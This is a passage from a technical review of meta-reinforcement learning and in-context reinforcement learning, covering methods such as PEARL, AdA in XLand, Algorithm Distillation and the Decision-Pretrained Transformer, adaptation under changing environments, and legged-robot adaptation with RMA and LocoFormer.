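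In a new environment, PEARL has no context, so it draws z from a standard normal distribution. It acts on this z for an episode, adds the resulting experience to its context, and draws a new z from the updated distribution. As the context grows, z should settle on values that suit the task. Like Thompson sampling, PEARL does not choose actions for the information they would provide. Its main practical advantage is that it can reuse stored experience during training, so it needs less new experience.

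*VariBAD* (2019) gives the policy the whole distribution over the task variable instead of a single guess, so the policy can account for uncertainty about the task. In a grid world with a hidden goal, VariBAD came close to the Bayes-optimal strategy, which is the best possible one for an agent that does not know at first where the goal is. From the third episode, it matched an agent that knew the goal in advance. The paper's other tests used simulated robots from the standard meta-reinforcement-learning benchmarks.

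### Tests with changed physics and new manipulation tasks

*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) compared how RL² and ordinary deep reinforcement learning handled changes in physics on six control problems, including balancing a pole on a cart and making a one-legged robot hop. Each problem had a version with fixed physical parameters, one with parameters drawn at random from a range around the defaults, and one with parameters drawn from outside that range.

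Two ordinary algorithms, A2C and PPO, performed fairly well with new parameters from the training range. RL² was difficult to train and performed worse than both with the same training resources. All methods performed worse with parameters outside the training range.

One possible reason is that a single policy can often handle moderate changes in physics, which leaves little for adaptation to add. RL² also has to learn both how to use its memory and how to balance or hop. The results are evidence against using RL² in practice at that training budget, but they do not show how well it would have adapted after successful training.

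Meta-World, a benchmark for simulated robot arms, let researchers test much larger differences between tasks. Its ML1 tests vary the goal position within one skill, such as pushing an object. ML45 trains an agent on 45 manipulation tasks and tests it on five others. *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer encoder-decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that leading meta-reinforcement-learning algorithms usually struggled with an unseen manipulation task after training on ten or even 45 tasks.

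### The 2022 comparison with fine-tuning

Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, argued that most earlier tests of meta-reinforcement learning had used variations of one task, and asked whether it would also help with different tasks. They compared it with multi-task pre-training, in which one policy learns all the training tasks together and then continues with ordinary reinforcement learning on the new task.

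They compared this with RL², PEARL and Reptile, a simpler relative of MAML. Reptile takes several gradient steps on one training task, moves the initial weights part of the way towards the trained weights, and repeats with another task. All agents took images as input.

| Benchmark | Training set | Test set | Practice on each test task | Meta-learning methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coinrun, a platform game from Procgen | 100, 1,000 or 10,000 levels | 20 new levels | 2 million steps | Reptile, RL² |
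| RLBench, tasks for a robot arm | 10 tasks | 1 new task, in five different splits | Online practice, with 0, 1 or 2 demonstrations | Reptile, PEARL |
| Atari games | Up to 10 games | 5 new games | 100,000 steps | Reptile, PEARL |

In Coinrun, the fine-tuned multi-task policy learned the new levels fastest and reached the highest scores, whether it had trained on 100 levels or 10,000. Reptile also improved but stayed behind. RL² did not improve on the new levels. Poor training performance cannot explain this, because with 10,000 training levels RL² had earned a slightly higher training reward than multi-task training (7.8 compared with 7.5).

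On RLBench, fine-tuning without demonstrations did about as well as Reptile and much better than PEARL or training from scratch. Part of the benefit was there before any practice on the test tasks. Without having trained on either task, the multi-task policy pushed a button in 63% of attempts and picked up a cup in 36%. On the other three test tasks, its initial success rate was between 0% and 3%.

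On Atari, by contrast, neither fine-tuning nor Reptile had a consistent advantage over a network trained from scratch, and PEARL again failed to improve with experience. Hardly anything useful carried over between the games, so the similar performance of fine-tuning and Reptile is little evidence of which method adapts better.

Mandi and colleagues suggest that PEARL failed because its training tasks were too easy to tell apart. A single image is enough to distinguish Pong from Breakout, so the policy never has to rely on the task variable. In PEARL's original tests, the observations were similar or identical across variations, and the agent had to use its experience to find out what to do.

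They also tested PEARL on an RLBench task in which only the button's colour changed, and there it did improve without any change to its weights. This confirms that PEARL can adapt to variations of one task, but it is weaker evidence for their explanation, since the button's colour is visible too. When they fine-tuned PEARL's weights on three new Atari games, it performed about as well as the other fine-tuned agents. Meta-learning had therefore not made the network unsuitable for further training, but updating the task variable alone was not enough.

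### How far the result reaches

Pre-training probably did badly in the MAML experiments, but not in this comparison, because the MAML agents could not see which task they faced. A policy that recognizes each game can learn to play both Pong and Breakout without compromising between them, whereas a cheetah that cannot see whether it should run forward or backward has to compromise until it has received some reward. Mandi and colleagues deliberately chose tasks without this ambiguity, so their comparison left out the situation in which learning to identify the task should help most.

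Even hidden variations don't guarantee an advantage for meta-learning. Mandi and colleagues cite earlier work in which pre-training on many variations, followed by fine-tuning, performed about as well as meta-reinforcement learning on existing benchmarks, which gave the agent the state directly instead of images.

The amount of practice allowed also favours methods that learn by changing their weights. Two million steps in Coinrun allow about 30 rounds of PPO updates, each based on roughly 65,000 steps, whereas one MAML update for the cheetah used 4,000 steps. The comparison shows which agent learns best over long practice, but not which does best in the first few episodes, when a learned memory should be most useful.

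The evidence is also uneven across algorithms, since Reptile was the only meta-learning method tested on all three benchmarks. RL² was tested only on Coinrun because the other two benchmarks used learning algorithms that reuse old experience, which RL² was not designed for. Reptile's training reward on 10,000 Coinrun levels was 5.3, compared with 7.5 for multi-task training, so its weaker results on new levels may partly reflect poor training rather than a poor ability to adapt.

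The results are strong evidence against using these three algorithms, in their original form, as a default for visually distinct tasks, but much weaker evidence about meta-learning on a larger scale. Mandi and colleagues warn that ten tasks may be too few to learn representations that transfer well. Ten tasks are also very few for learning a general way to learn. Later projects have trained on far larger collections of tasks, notably in the XLand game worlds, and have extended meta-reinforcement learning to language models.

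The benefit of adding training tasks depends on how the tasks vary. Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, distinguished variety in layout from variety in rewards in a grid world where both could change. Adding training layouts or reward functions improved the performance of a version of RL² on new tasks, but closing the gap between training and test performance required many of both.

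### Imitation from a few demonstrations

*Comparing the Efficacy of Fine-Tuning and Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Policy Imitation* (Patacchiola, Hofmann and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods on imitation instead of trial and error. The agent received a few recordings of another policy's states and actions, without rewards. That policy had learned to control a variant of a simulated robot, with a different limb length or body mass, for example. The dataset contained 154 such variants.

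The fine-tuning method simply trained a policy by reinforcement learning on the standard robot, then adjusted the weights to reproduce the recorded actions. It needed only that one environment during training, while meta-learning needed recordings from many robot variants. Even so, fine-tuning reached an imitation loss similar to meta-learning's on many tasks when it had a medium or large number of recordings.

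This result extends the case for fine-tuning to variations of a single task, since the robots differed only in their bodies. The claim does not cover the smallest numbers of recorded demonstrations, where meta-learning should have its greatest advantage. Because the demonstrations already show what to do, the robots also did not have to search for rewards, the step that makes adaptation demanding in reinforcement learning.

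### New goals since 2025

Later work has concentrated on tasks outside the training distribution. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Aware Virtual Training*, start from PEARL and add imaginary tasks to its training. Their method, TAVT, works in three stages:

1. It trains the encoder so that the distance between two tasks' codes matches the difference in their rewards and dynamics. Running at speed 1 should be closer to running at speed 2 than to running at speed 3.
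2. It mixes the codes of several training tasks to create a virtual one. The mixing weights sum to 1 but can be negative, so a virtual task may lie beyond the training tasks. With two tasks at speeds 1 and 3 and the standard setting, the weights run from −0.5 to 1.5 and could ideally produce speeds from 0 to 4.
3. A learned model generates rewards and next states for the virtual task, and the policy trains on these together with real experience.

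Kim and colleagues tested TAVT and several older methods on two ML1 skills, reaching and pushing. They divided the box of possible goal positions into 125 cells. In the "inside" test, the agent trained on goals in the outer cells and had to reach goals in the central 27. The "outside" test reversed this. TAVT had two exploratory episodes before the one that counted. The success rates for pushing were:

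| Method | Same goal region as in training | New goals inside | New goals outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 94% | 78% | 55% |
| RL² | 98% | 79% | 38% |
| VariBAD | 88% | 83% | 65% |
| PEARL | 61% | 79% | 55% |
| TAVT | 98% | 98% | 92% |

RL²'s success rate fell by 60 percentage points when the goals moved outside the training region, while TAVT's fell by six. TAVT's drop is smaller than the eight-point variation between its training runs. On the reaching task, TAVT succeeded in at least 96% of attempts in all three tests.

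The older methods ran with their default settings, so better tuning might improve their results. The table also gives only success rates after adaptation. Without a score from before the agent explored, we cannot calculate a recovered share or tell how much of TAVT's advantage comes from adaptation rather than from a policy that already generalizes better.

Kim and colleagues also varied the target speeds, directions, goals and body masses of simulated robots. In three of these six tests, TAVT came close to an agent that had trained on both the training and the test tasks. In one of the three, a walking robot trained with at most half or at least three times its normal body mass, then had to walk with masses in between. These results are good evidence that virtual tasks help when a few continuous quantities describe the change. But every new task was a version of a familiar one, and mixing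 the codes for pushing and reaching would not obviously produce the skill of opening a drawer.

### New rewards and new skills in 2026

Designers also cannot anticipate every reward function an agent will meet. Grigsby and colleagues address this limitation with MetaBFM, which combines meta-reinforcement learning with a behaviour foundation model, a network that learns many behaviours without task rewards. The model represents each state as a list of features φ(s) and assumes that any reward is approximately a weighted sum of them, φ(s)·z. After deployment, the agent estimates the weights z from the rewards it receives and follows the behaviour it has learned for those weights.

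On their own, such models fail when the dynamics vary, because they average their actions over different environments. Grigsby and colleagues therefore add a network that infers the current dynamics from recent experience. They tested this addition separately on a simulated humanoid that had to copy recorded movements under varying wind and gravity. A model trained without these disturbances had a position error of 117.2 under normal conditions. Training across all the conditions raised the error to 132.7, and inferring the dynamics reduced it to 121.5, removing 72% of the increase. Under conditions outside the training range, the error was 145.9, which is 20% higher than within it.

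The full MetaBFM method can follow the rewards used in training, explore, or infer a new reward. In one experiment, the agent trained on 10,000 variants of a two-legged walker, always with a reward for walking forward. Standard meta-reinforcement learning did well on forward walking but failed to respond to rewards for walking backward, crouching or walking in a crouch. MetaBFM kept improving on these tasks well beyond the two episodes of a training trial. However, it adapted more slowly, and on ordinary walking it performed clearly worse when inferring the reward than when following the familiar reward directly.

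On Meta-World, MetaBFM succeeded almost perfectly on new variations of six ML1 skills and matched standard meta-reinforcement learning on the 45 training tasks of ML45. It failed on the five held-out manipulation tasks, both when it followed rewards directly and when it tried to infer them. Grigsby and colleagues then gave the agent a new, simpler reward for reaching hidden positions that it had visited while exploring. With this reward, it improved over many episodes in all 50 environments, including the five where it had failed to learn the actual task.

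## Agents that learn from their own history without changing their weights

RL² could learn a new task in its memory with its weights fixed, but its early successes were on small problems. DeepMind later scaled up the same kind of training to billions of tasks and produced an agent that adapts to most new tasks of a similar kind within minutes. Other researchers trained networks on recorded data, so the networks did not have to explore during training. In both approaches, the agent's history holds everything it learns after deployment. This works well while the environment stays the same, but if it changes again, part of that history becomes misleading.

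### The Adaptive Agent and XLand

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Adaptive Agent, or AdA. AdA sees through a first-person camera and acts in XLand 2.0, a simulated 3D environment with more than 10⁴⁰ possible tasks. Each task combines a world (the terrain and the objects in it) with a game that sets a goal, such as bringing two particular objects close together. The agent earns reward only while the goal is met.

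The game also has *production rules*, which turn objects into other objects when a condition is met. One rule might be that when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both disappear and a purple cube appears. The agent may see the whole rule, part of it or none of it. For example, it may know which two objects the rule involves but not what triggers it. It then has to experiment, and a wrong combination can destroy an object it needs.

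The agent gets several attempts at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. (Bauer and colleagues call each attempt a "trial", the word Duan and colleagues used for the whole series.) The agent keeps its memory between attempts, while the world returns to its starting state except for the direction the agent faces. If the agent learns in the first attempt that two objects destroy each other, it can avoid combining them in the second. Training used one to six attempts per task, and the memory started empty for each new task.

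Three additions made this training work at a large scale:

- **Memory.** AdA uses a transformer, a network that can look up earlier steps directly through a mechanism called attention. A recurrent network like that of RL² has to compress everything into one hidden state. In the main single-player experiment, the memory covered 1,800 steps, enough for six attempts of the maximum length.
- **Curriculum.** Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard to learn from. *Prioritised level replay* keeps an archive of the tasks on which the agent has the highest estimated regret, and often trains on those again. It uses only the regret in the last attempt, because the aim is to find tasks that the agent still can't do well after it has had time to adapt.
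- **Distillation.** For the first four billion steps, the agent also learns to imitate a smaller agent that has already been trained. Without this help, a transformer with 265 million parameters did worse than one with 23 million. With it, the larger one was clearly better.

The main single-player agent had 353 million parameters in total and trained for 100 billion steps on tasks from a pool of 25 billion.

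### How much AdA improved with more attempts

Bauer and colleagues tested AdA on 1,000 new tasks from the same generator and on 30 single-player tasks they wrote by hand. For each task, they divided the agent's reward in its last attempt by the reward of a copy fine-tuned on the test tasks. A score of 1 therefore approximates what AdA could achieve with unlimited practice.

| Attempts allowed | Result on new tasks |
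|---|---|
| 1 | As good as an agent trained only on single attempts |
| 2 | The most marked improvement over one attempt |
| 3, 5, 8 and 13 | Further improvement; with more attempts, AdA did better on over 80% of the generated tasks |
| More than 13 | No further improvement, unless training had included longer series |

The first row shows that learning to adapt did not make AdA worse at tasks it had only one chance to solve. But an attempt can last 300 steps, and AdA can already learn something during it, so the one-attempt score is not strictly zero-shot performance. The improvement between attempts also leaves out any adaptation within the first. The scores exclude the reward that AdA gives up in its early attempts, so they measure its final performance, not its regret.

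These tasks have no "pre-shift" score because AdA has never played them. We can instead compare AdA with the fine-tuned copy, whose score is set to 1. If AdA scored 0.5 with one attempt and 0.8 with eight, adaptation would have closed (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 60%, of the gap to the fine-tuned copy.

A hand-written task called Wrong Pair Disappears shows where the improvement comes from. When given one or two attempts, AdA tries different combinations of objects and either comes across the solution or reaches a dead end. Once it has found the solution, it collects the right objects more directly in later attempts. When given eight attempts, it performs nearly as well on the last one as the fine-tuned copy.

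AdA can also learn from demonstrations, although it never trained on them. In one experiment, a fine-tuned agent controlled the first attempt while AdA received the observations. AdA then scored higher in every later attempt than it did without the demonstration, but it did not match the demonstrator, so it used only part of the information.

Bauer and colleagues trained a separate agent on cooperative two-player tasks. Given more attempts, it improved on almost 90% of the new tasks. Two copies of this agent did much better together than one copy paired with a partner that acted at random, even on tasks that a single player could solve. In some tasks the two copies learned to divide the work, for example by passing objects over a wall.

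### Comparison with people, and tasks AdA could not learn

On the 30 hand-written tasks, both AdA and human players improved with more attempts. On most tasks, AdA's score rose at least as steeply as theirs, especially in the first few attempts. This supports the claim that AdA adapts about as quickly as people do in XLand, but it is weaker evidence about who performs better overall, because the human players reported lag that may have lowered their scores. Bauer and colleagues therefore also compared each group with its own best score, which corrects for a constant handicap. AdA had also spent 100 billion steps in XLand before the test, so its prior suited these tasks very well.

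People could solve the Spacer Tool task, which requires using one object as a tool to move another, but AdA could not. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand, so AdA had little incentive to learn this in training. In early tests, using human demonstrations worked remarkably well on some tasks but could not overcome gaps of this kind in AdA's training. People failed the Small Workstation task even when they could see all the rules, probably because it required complicated control. A low score can therefore reflect either slow learning or poor control.

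The generated tasks outside the 80% may not all be failures to adapt, since they may include some that AdA already did well on at its first attempt as well as some it never solved.

### Effects of scale and task diversity

Bauer and colleagues changed one part of the system at a time to see which parts mattered. They used a single training run for most of these comparisons because results varied little between runs.

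| What they changed | Comparison | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Type of memory | Recurrent network, recurrent network with attention, transformer | The plain recurrent network failed to adapt; adding attention recovered most of the transformer's advantage |
| Choice of tasks | Random sampling or a curriculum | Both curricula they tried were much better than random sampling |
| Size of transformer | 6 million to 265 million parameters | Higher scores, especially with more attempts |
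| Length of memory | 600 to 4,200 steps | Higher scores, especially with more attempts |
| Number of training tasks | 200 million or 25 billion | Higher scores with more tasks, especially for the larger transformer |

More parameters and a longer memory helped AdA most when it had many attempts, so they improved its ability to adapt more than its first-attempt performance. The gains were also largest on the tasks where AdA scored lowest. On suitably scaled axes, scores rose roughly in a straight line with size. But the largest transformer was only 44 times the size of the smallest, which is a narrow range for a scaling law, and the largest was not always the best choice for a given amount of computation.

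A longer memory helped AdA even when a shorter one could already hold the whole series of attempts. However, it did not help AdA adapt over longer series unless training had also included them. RL² had shown a similar limit in its mazes. When Bauer and colleagues raised the maximum number of attempts in training from 6 to 24 and lengthened the memory, AdA kept improving over series that lasted more than half an hour.

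AdA's smaller pool had 200 million tasks, against ten robot-arm tasks in the comparison by Mandi and colleagues, and it still produced lower scores than the larger pool. But all XLand tasks share the same controls and the same language for goals and rules. The results show that great variety within such a family helps an agent adapt to new tasks from that family, but not that it would help the agent learn an Atari game or use a robot arm. *Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) generates more abstract tasks, MDPs with random transitions and rewards that are not tied to one game.

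### Learning to adapt from recorded data

AdA had to collect its own experience while it learned how to adapt. In 2023, two methods showed that a transformer can learn how to adapt from recorded experience, using ordinary supervised prediction. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) explains that the two methods differ in what the transformer predicts.

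*Algorithm Distillation*, by Laskin and colleagues, starts with an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, such as PPO, that learns each of many training tasks from scratch. The researchers save its complete learning history on each task, from the first poor episodes to the last good ones, and train a transformer to predict the algorithm's next action from the history so far. That history has to span several episodes, because a single episode would not include the improvement from one to the next.

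In a new task, the transformer's own actions and rewards form the history. At first this history resembles the start of a recorded learning run, so the transformer acts as the learning algorithm did at that stage. As rewards accumulate, the most likely next action becomes that of a slightly better policy. Taking that action makes the history resemble a later stage of learning, so the score rises while the weights stay fixed. In the problem with ten doors, for example, the recordings might come from an algorithm that tries the doors in order until one succeeds and then keeps choosing it. After failures at doors 1 and 2, the next recorded action is always door 3, so a transformer that predicts the recorded actions correctly also carries out the search.

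The *Decision-Pretrained Transformer*, or DPT, by Lee and colleagues, learns to predict the best action for the task instead. Its training has three steps:

1. Draw a task and record some interactions with it. Any policy can produce them, even one that acts at random.
2. Label the recording with the best action a* in that task.
3. Train the transformer to predict a* from the recording D, and from shorter parts of it, by minimizing −log π(a* | D), where π(a | D) is the probability it gives to action a.

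The same recording D can come from tasks with different best actions. If P(a | D) is the probability that a is the best action given D, the average loss is

−Σₐ P(a | D) log π(a | D),

which is smallest when π(a | D) = P(a | D). A perfectly trained DPT therefore chooses each action with the probability that it is the best one. This is the same as Thompson sampling.

With ten doors, this DPT first gives each door a probability of 1/10. After two failures, it gives 1/8 to each of the remaining eight doors, and after a success it always opens the door that worked. On average, it finds the right door as quickly as the ideal learner.

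| | Algorithm Distillation | Decision-Pretrained Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Training input | Learning histories of a reinforcement-learning algorithm | Interactions recorded under any policy |
| Prediction | The algorithm's next action | The best action for the task |
| What the designer needs | Complete learning runs on many tasks | The best action for every training task |
| Why the score rises | The transformer continues a pattern of improvement | New evidence rules out actions that are not the best |

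Each target has a weakness. Algorithm Distillation imitates the original algorithm, including any inefficient exploration. A perfect DPT only chooses actions that could be the best, even when another action would be more informative. Like Thompson sampling, it would ignore the four revealing options in the experiment by Simchowitz and colleagues.

### Filtered histories and proofs of emergence

Later work has tried to improve the training data and to explain why the method works. The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, July 2026) describes a 2025 method that filters the learning histories before training, so that the transformer can learn the pattern of improvement more easily. Other work from 2025 replaces pure imitation with Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action and so depends less on having good actions to copy.

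Filtering can also remove episodes the transformer needs to learn from. If a designer deleted every episode without a reward from the ten-door recordings, the transformer would see only successes and never learn how to search. Run and Ding similarly recommend keeping the low-return episodes just after an environment changes, because they show that the old behaviour no longer works.

One theoretical question is whether a transformer with suitable weights could carry out a learning algorithm in its context. Run and Ding cite a 2026 result by Liang and Lai that, under certain conditions, a transformer can improve on the policy recorded in its context rather than repeat it.

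But training may fail to find such weights, as it did when RL² was trained on bandits with 50 options. Proofs of "emergence" therefore concern what training will produce. In 2025, Wang, Chandra and Zhang published an analysis of this kind for temporal-difference learning, which updates the estimated value of a state from the next reward and the estimated value of the next state. Their analysis covers an important part of reinforcement learning, but not how an agent explores or chooses actions.

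### Is the Decision-Pretrained Transformer a posterior sampler?

The argument that DPT performs Thompson sampling assumes unlimited training data and a network that can represent the right answer exactly. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues tested whether real networks behave this way. They define a posterior sampler broadly, as any agent whose action probabilities equal those of one that updates a prior with Bayes' rule, draws a task from the posterior, and follows a fixed rule for that task.

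They trained small four-layer transformers on three kinds of bandit problem. In the first, each of five options gave a noisy reward around an unknown average. In the second, each of five options paid 1 or 0 with an unknown probability. The third had ten options whose average rewards all depended on two hidden numbers. Training used 80,000 tasks for each of the first two problems and 800,000 for the third.

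Chen and colleagues first tested whether the network ignores irrelevant details of its history. In the first two problems, all the useful information is in how often the agent chose each option and the total reward from each. An option that paid 0.2 and then 0.8 should look the same to the network as one that paid 0.8 and then 0.2. With the noisy rewards of the first problem, it should also look the same as one that paid 0.5 twice. The researchers altered histories while preserving the counts and totals, either by sorting the choices by reward or by replacing each option's rewards with different values that had the same average. For each test, they compared the network's action probabilities before and after the change on 5,000 histories.

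The second test uses a rule that applies to all Bayesian beliefs. New evidence may change the probability an agent assigns to something, but the expected change must be zero, or the agent should already have changed that probability. Suppose two of the ten doors have failed, so the agent gives door 3 a probability of 1/8. If it opens door 3, this probability becomes 1 with a chance of 1/8 and 0 otherwise. If it opens one of the other seven untried doors, the probability becomes 0 with a chance of 1/8 and 1/7 otherwise. The average is 1/8 in both cases. A quantity with this property is called a martingale.

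This test requires a network that predicts future rewards as well as actions, which DPT can't do, so Chen and colleagues built two variants. DPT′ predicts the best action together with its reward. GDPT predicts the next action and reward in recordings of Thompson sampling, so it resembles Algorithm Distillation. Each variant generated 5,000 possible continuations of each starting history, and Chen and colleagues compared its average action probabilities at the end with those at the start.

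| Network | Altered histories: tests with a significant difference | Imagined continuations: tests with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| DPT | 56 of 56 | Not possible |
| DPT′ | 56 of 56 | 80 of 80 |
| GDPT | 56 of 56 | 78 of 80 |

The threshold for significance was p < 0.05. For DPT, the largest p-value was 0.00023, and several were below 10⁻³⁰⁰. The two GDPT results that were not significant had p-values of 0.099 and 0.094, and both occurred in the problem with rewards of 1 or 0.

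Transformers normally process input in order, which could explain why sorting the history matters. Chen and colleagues changed DPT and DPT′ so that order could not affect the result, and repeated the tests on the first bandit problem. Sorting then had no effect, but replacing the rewards still did, and DPT′ still failed every test with imagined continuations. Sensitivity to order was therefore not the main cause.

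Chen and colleagues conclude that these networks do not behave as posterior samplers in practice. The evidence against exact posterior sampling is strong, but a test with 5,000 samples can detect a very small bias, so the tiny p-values don't mean that the networks are far from exact. In the first bandit problem, GDPT's regret closely followed that of Thompson sampling even though its action probabilities differed, so a network can adapt well without following Bayes' rule exactly.

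The networks were also small, and the theory guarantees posterior sampling only for a sufficiently powerful network, so larger ones might come closer. The tests covered only bandits, where actions don't affect later states. Regret bounds for Thompson sampling don't automatically apply to a trained transformer, so researchers have to measure its regret directly.

### When the environment changes again

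All these methods assume that the task stays the same while the history grows. AdA started each new task with an empty memory, so it never had to separate outdated memories from current ones. An agent has to do this if the environment changes midway and the old evidence stays in the context.

Suppose an agent has pressed the left button 80 times and received a point every time. It has pressed the right button 20 times and received 4 points. Then, without warning, the left button stops giving points and the right one starts giving a point every time. If the agent always presses the button with the higher average over its whole history, it will press left another 321 times before left's average falls below right's 20%. If it averages only the last ten results for each button, and two of right's last ten presses earned a point, it will switch after left fails 9 times.

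An agent that keeps only ten results and forgets the rest has noisy estimates, and it has to relearn the old environment if that environment returns. Run and Ding therefore call a piece of evidence *valid* if it improves the agent's decisions in the current environment. Validity doesn't depend on age, so an old record may become valid again and a recent one may already be misleading.

Run and Ding describe several ways in which an agent can fail:

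- It copies behaviour that earned high rewards before the change.
- It notices new rewards, but a long old history outweighs them, so it changes its behaviour too late.
- It shortens its history into a summary and loses the one event that showed the change.
- It treats an old action as if it still had the same effect, for example after someone has swapped the left and right buttons.
- It forgets too much and cannot reuse what it knew when an earlier environment returns.

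The training data can encourage such failures. If each training history comes from a single unchanging task, old evidence is always reliable, so training does not teach the transformer when to discount it. Adding more tasks of this kind does not solve the problem. Run and Ding recommend training on histories that include a change, where the agent has to abandon what worked before to earn more reward.

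They also propose a test that directly measures the harm from old evidence. After a change, the same agent, with fixed weights, acts in the same situation with four different histories: none, current evidence only, current evidence plus old evidence, and its own history with everything before the change removed. If it scores 70 with current evidence only and 50 when old evidence is added, the old evidence lowers its score by 20 points. If removing the history from before the change restores its performance, the agent can handle the new environment but has trouble recognizing the change. A further test brings back the original environment to identify agents that perform well only because they forget everything quickly.

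The usual measure of loss in a changing environment is *dynamic regret*, which compares the agent at each moment with the best policy for the environment at that moment. *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Ito and Imaizumi, 2025) proves that transformers can achieve nearly optimal dynamic regret by approximating strategies designed for changing environments. An agent with fixed weights can therefore, in principle, adapt repeatedly. Run and Ding point out that there is still no theory of how regret depends on the length of the context and the amount of outdated evidence in it.

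One experiment cited in the survey shows such a recovery. Rentschler and Roberts (2025) used reinforcement learning to fine-tune the language model Llama 3.1 8B on Frozen Lake, a grid game where the player must reach a goal without falling into a hole. Training ran over multiple episodes so that the model could learn to use its earlier attempts. In the test, the map changed without warning after 30 episodes. The model's score dropped and then recovered almost to its earlier level, even though its weights were fixed and the episodes from the old map could mislead it.

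Run and Ding regard this as a useful proof of concept. The model's training also included map changes, so the experiment does not show that an agent trained only on fixed maps would recover. The experiment also tested only one type of change, in a small game where a few failed attempts can reveal that the old route no longer works. Comparing the agent with a copy whose history begins at the change would show how much of the temporary drop in performance came from outdated evidence and how much from having to explore a new map.

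## Walking robots under new loads and on new ground

A walking robot that steps onto ice may fall and damage itself within a second, whereas a game agent can lose an attempt and start again. The hidden conditions the robot faces are physical, such as the load on its back, the grip of the ground and the strength of its motors. It can adapt by estimating a short summary of these conditions, by keeping a longer memory of its movements, or by changing its policy's weights as it walks. The first two methods work well under conditions like those in training. Changing the weights can help under other conditions, but in tests from October 2026 it recovered at most half of the lost performance.

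### Estimating the conditions from half a second of motion

The best-known way to estimate a summary is Rapid Motor Adaptation, or RMA. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, developed it for the A1, a four-legged robot that weighs about 12 kg. They ruled out collecting practice data in each new place, because a robot that could not yet walk there would keep falling. All training therefore takes place in simulation, in two stages:

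1. A policy learns to walk by reinforcement learning while the simulator reveals the hidden conditions e. These are 17 numbers for the load and its position, the strength of each motor, the friction and the local height of the ground. An encoder μ compresses them into eight numbers, z = μ(e). The policy then chooses target positions for the joints from z, the robot's current state and its previous action.
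2. A second network, the adaptation module, learns to estimate z without seeing e. It takes the last 50 states and actions as input, which cover half a second, and training minimizes the squared difference between its estimate and the true z.

The module can do this because the same command moves a joint differently under different conditions. For example, a knee may lag behind its target under a heavy load. On the real robot, the policy acts 100 times a second and the module updates its estimate about ten times a second, while all network weights stay fixed.

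Kumar and colleagues had the simulated robot walk with the module's own estimates of z during training, because using only the true z would have produced only smooth walking. The estimates were poor at first, so the module also learned from stumbles.

| Policy in simulation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| RMA with the adaptation module switched off | 52.1% |
| One robust policy for all conditions, without z | 62.4% |
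| Policy that uses estimates of the physical parameters themselves | 56.5% |
| RMA | 73.5% |
| Policy that receives the true z | 76.2% |

RMA closed 89% of the gap between the switched-off version and the policy with the true z. It closed 80% of the gap when measured from the robust policy, which is a fairer starting point because the switched-off version lacks an input it was trained to use.

### Why RMA works within its training range

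The simulated tests barely went beyond the training conditions. Loads ranged from 0 to 7 kg, compared with 0 to 6 kg in training, and friction coefficients from 0.04 to 6.0, compared with 0.05 to 4.5. The robot's prior was therefore nearly correct. Each step of normal walking also gave it evidence about the load and the ground, so it did not have to search for that evidence.

The estimate does not have to be exact either. If a heavier load and weaker motors require the same change of gait, the eight numbers can be the same for both. This may be why estimating the physical parameters themselves worked less well.

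The real A1 could still walk in some conditions outside its training range. It carried 12 kg, twice the highest training load, with a high success rate. It also walked down the stairs on a hiking trail in 70% of trials, although training had included no stairs. But each indoor test had at most five trials, and the robot sometimes fell after a sudden drop or when rocks blocked several legs. It had no camera, so it could react to an obstacle only after touching it.

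Even within the training range, a policy may not be able to infer everything it needs from recent motion. In *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots*, Kumar, Li and colleagues (2022) tested RMA on a simulation of the two-legged robot Cassie. RMA achieved a return of 273.6, compared with 340.0 for a policy that had access to the true conditions. Training the policy further with the module's imperfect estimates as input raised the return to 335.8. Most of the loss therefore came from the policy relying too heavily on those estimates, which more training in simulation could correct.

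Designers can also widen the training range, though this has drawbacks. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulated two-legged robot of about 19 kg carrying a 15 kg load. A policy trained with loads of up to 3 kg succeeded in only 3.3% of test segments. Another, trained with loads of up to 20 kg but no adaptation module, learned to walk on its knees, which counted as failure. RMA trained on the same wide range succeeded in 70% of segments, and in 94.7% on slippery ground. But RMA followed speed commands less accurately and used more power than a policy that Dai and colleagues tuned to each condition by adapting a predictive model.

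A robot that recognizes a change quickly may still fail to handle it. *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Li, Ai and colleagues, 2026) describes an RMA-style module that detects an added load or a restricted joint within 0.4 seconds. Although training covered up to 7 kg of extra weight, a real Go2, another four-legged robot, succeeded in only five of ten trials with 5 kg on its back, compared with none without adaptation. With 2.5 kg, adaptation raised the success rate from 30% to 70%.

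### LocoFormer's longer memory

Half a second of memory may be enough to estimate a load, but not to learn how an unfamiliar body works. *LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) therefore gave a transformer a memory of up to 896 steps, or about 18 seconds, which is kept after a fall. The transformer was trained as in RL², without a separate module to estimate physical conditions, on about 100,000 randomly generated robots with two or four legs, some with wheels.

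Liu and colleagues then tested the policy in simulation on ten existing robot models that it had not trained on. The score is the distance covered towards a goal, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Policy | Average over ten robots | TRON1, a biped without ankle joints |
|---|---|---|
| LocoFormer, straight away | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| LocoFormer, after 5 seconds of practice | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Recurrent network with the same training | 0.37 | 0.03 |
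| Transformer with a short memory that receives the body's measurements | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| Policy trained on the test robot itself | 0.99 | 1.00 |

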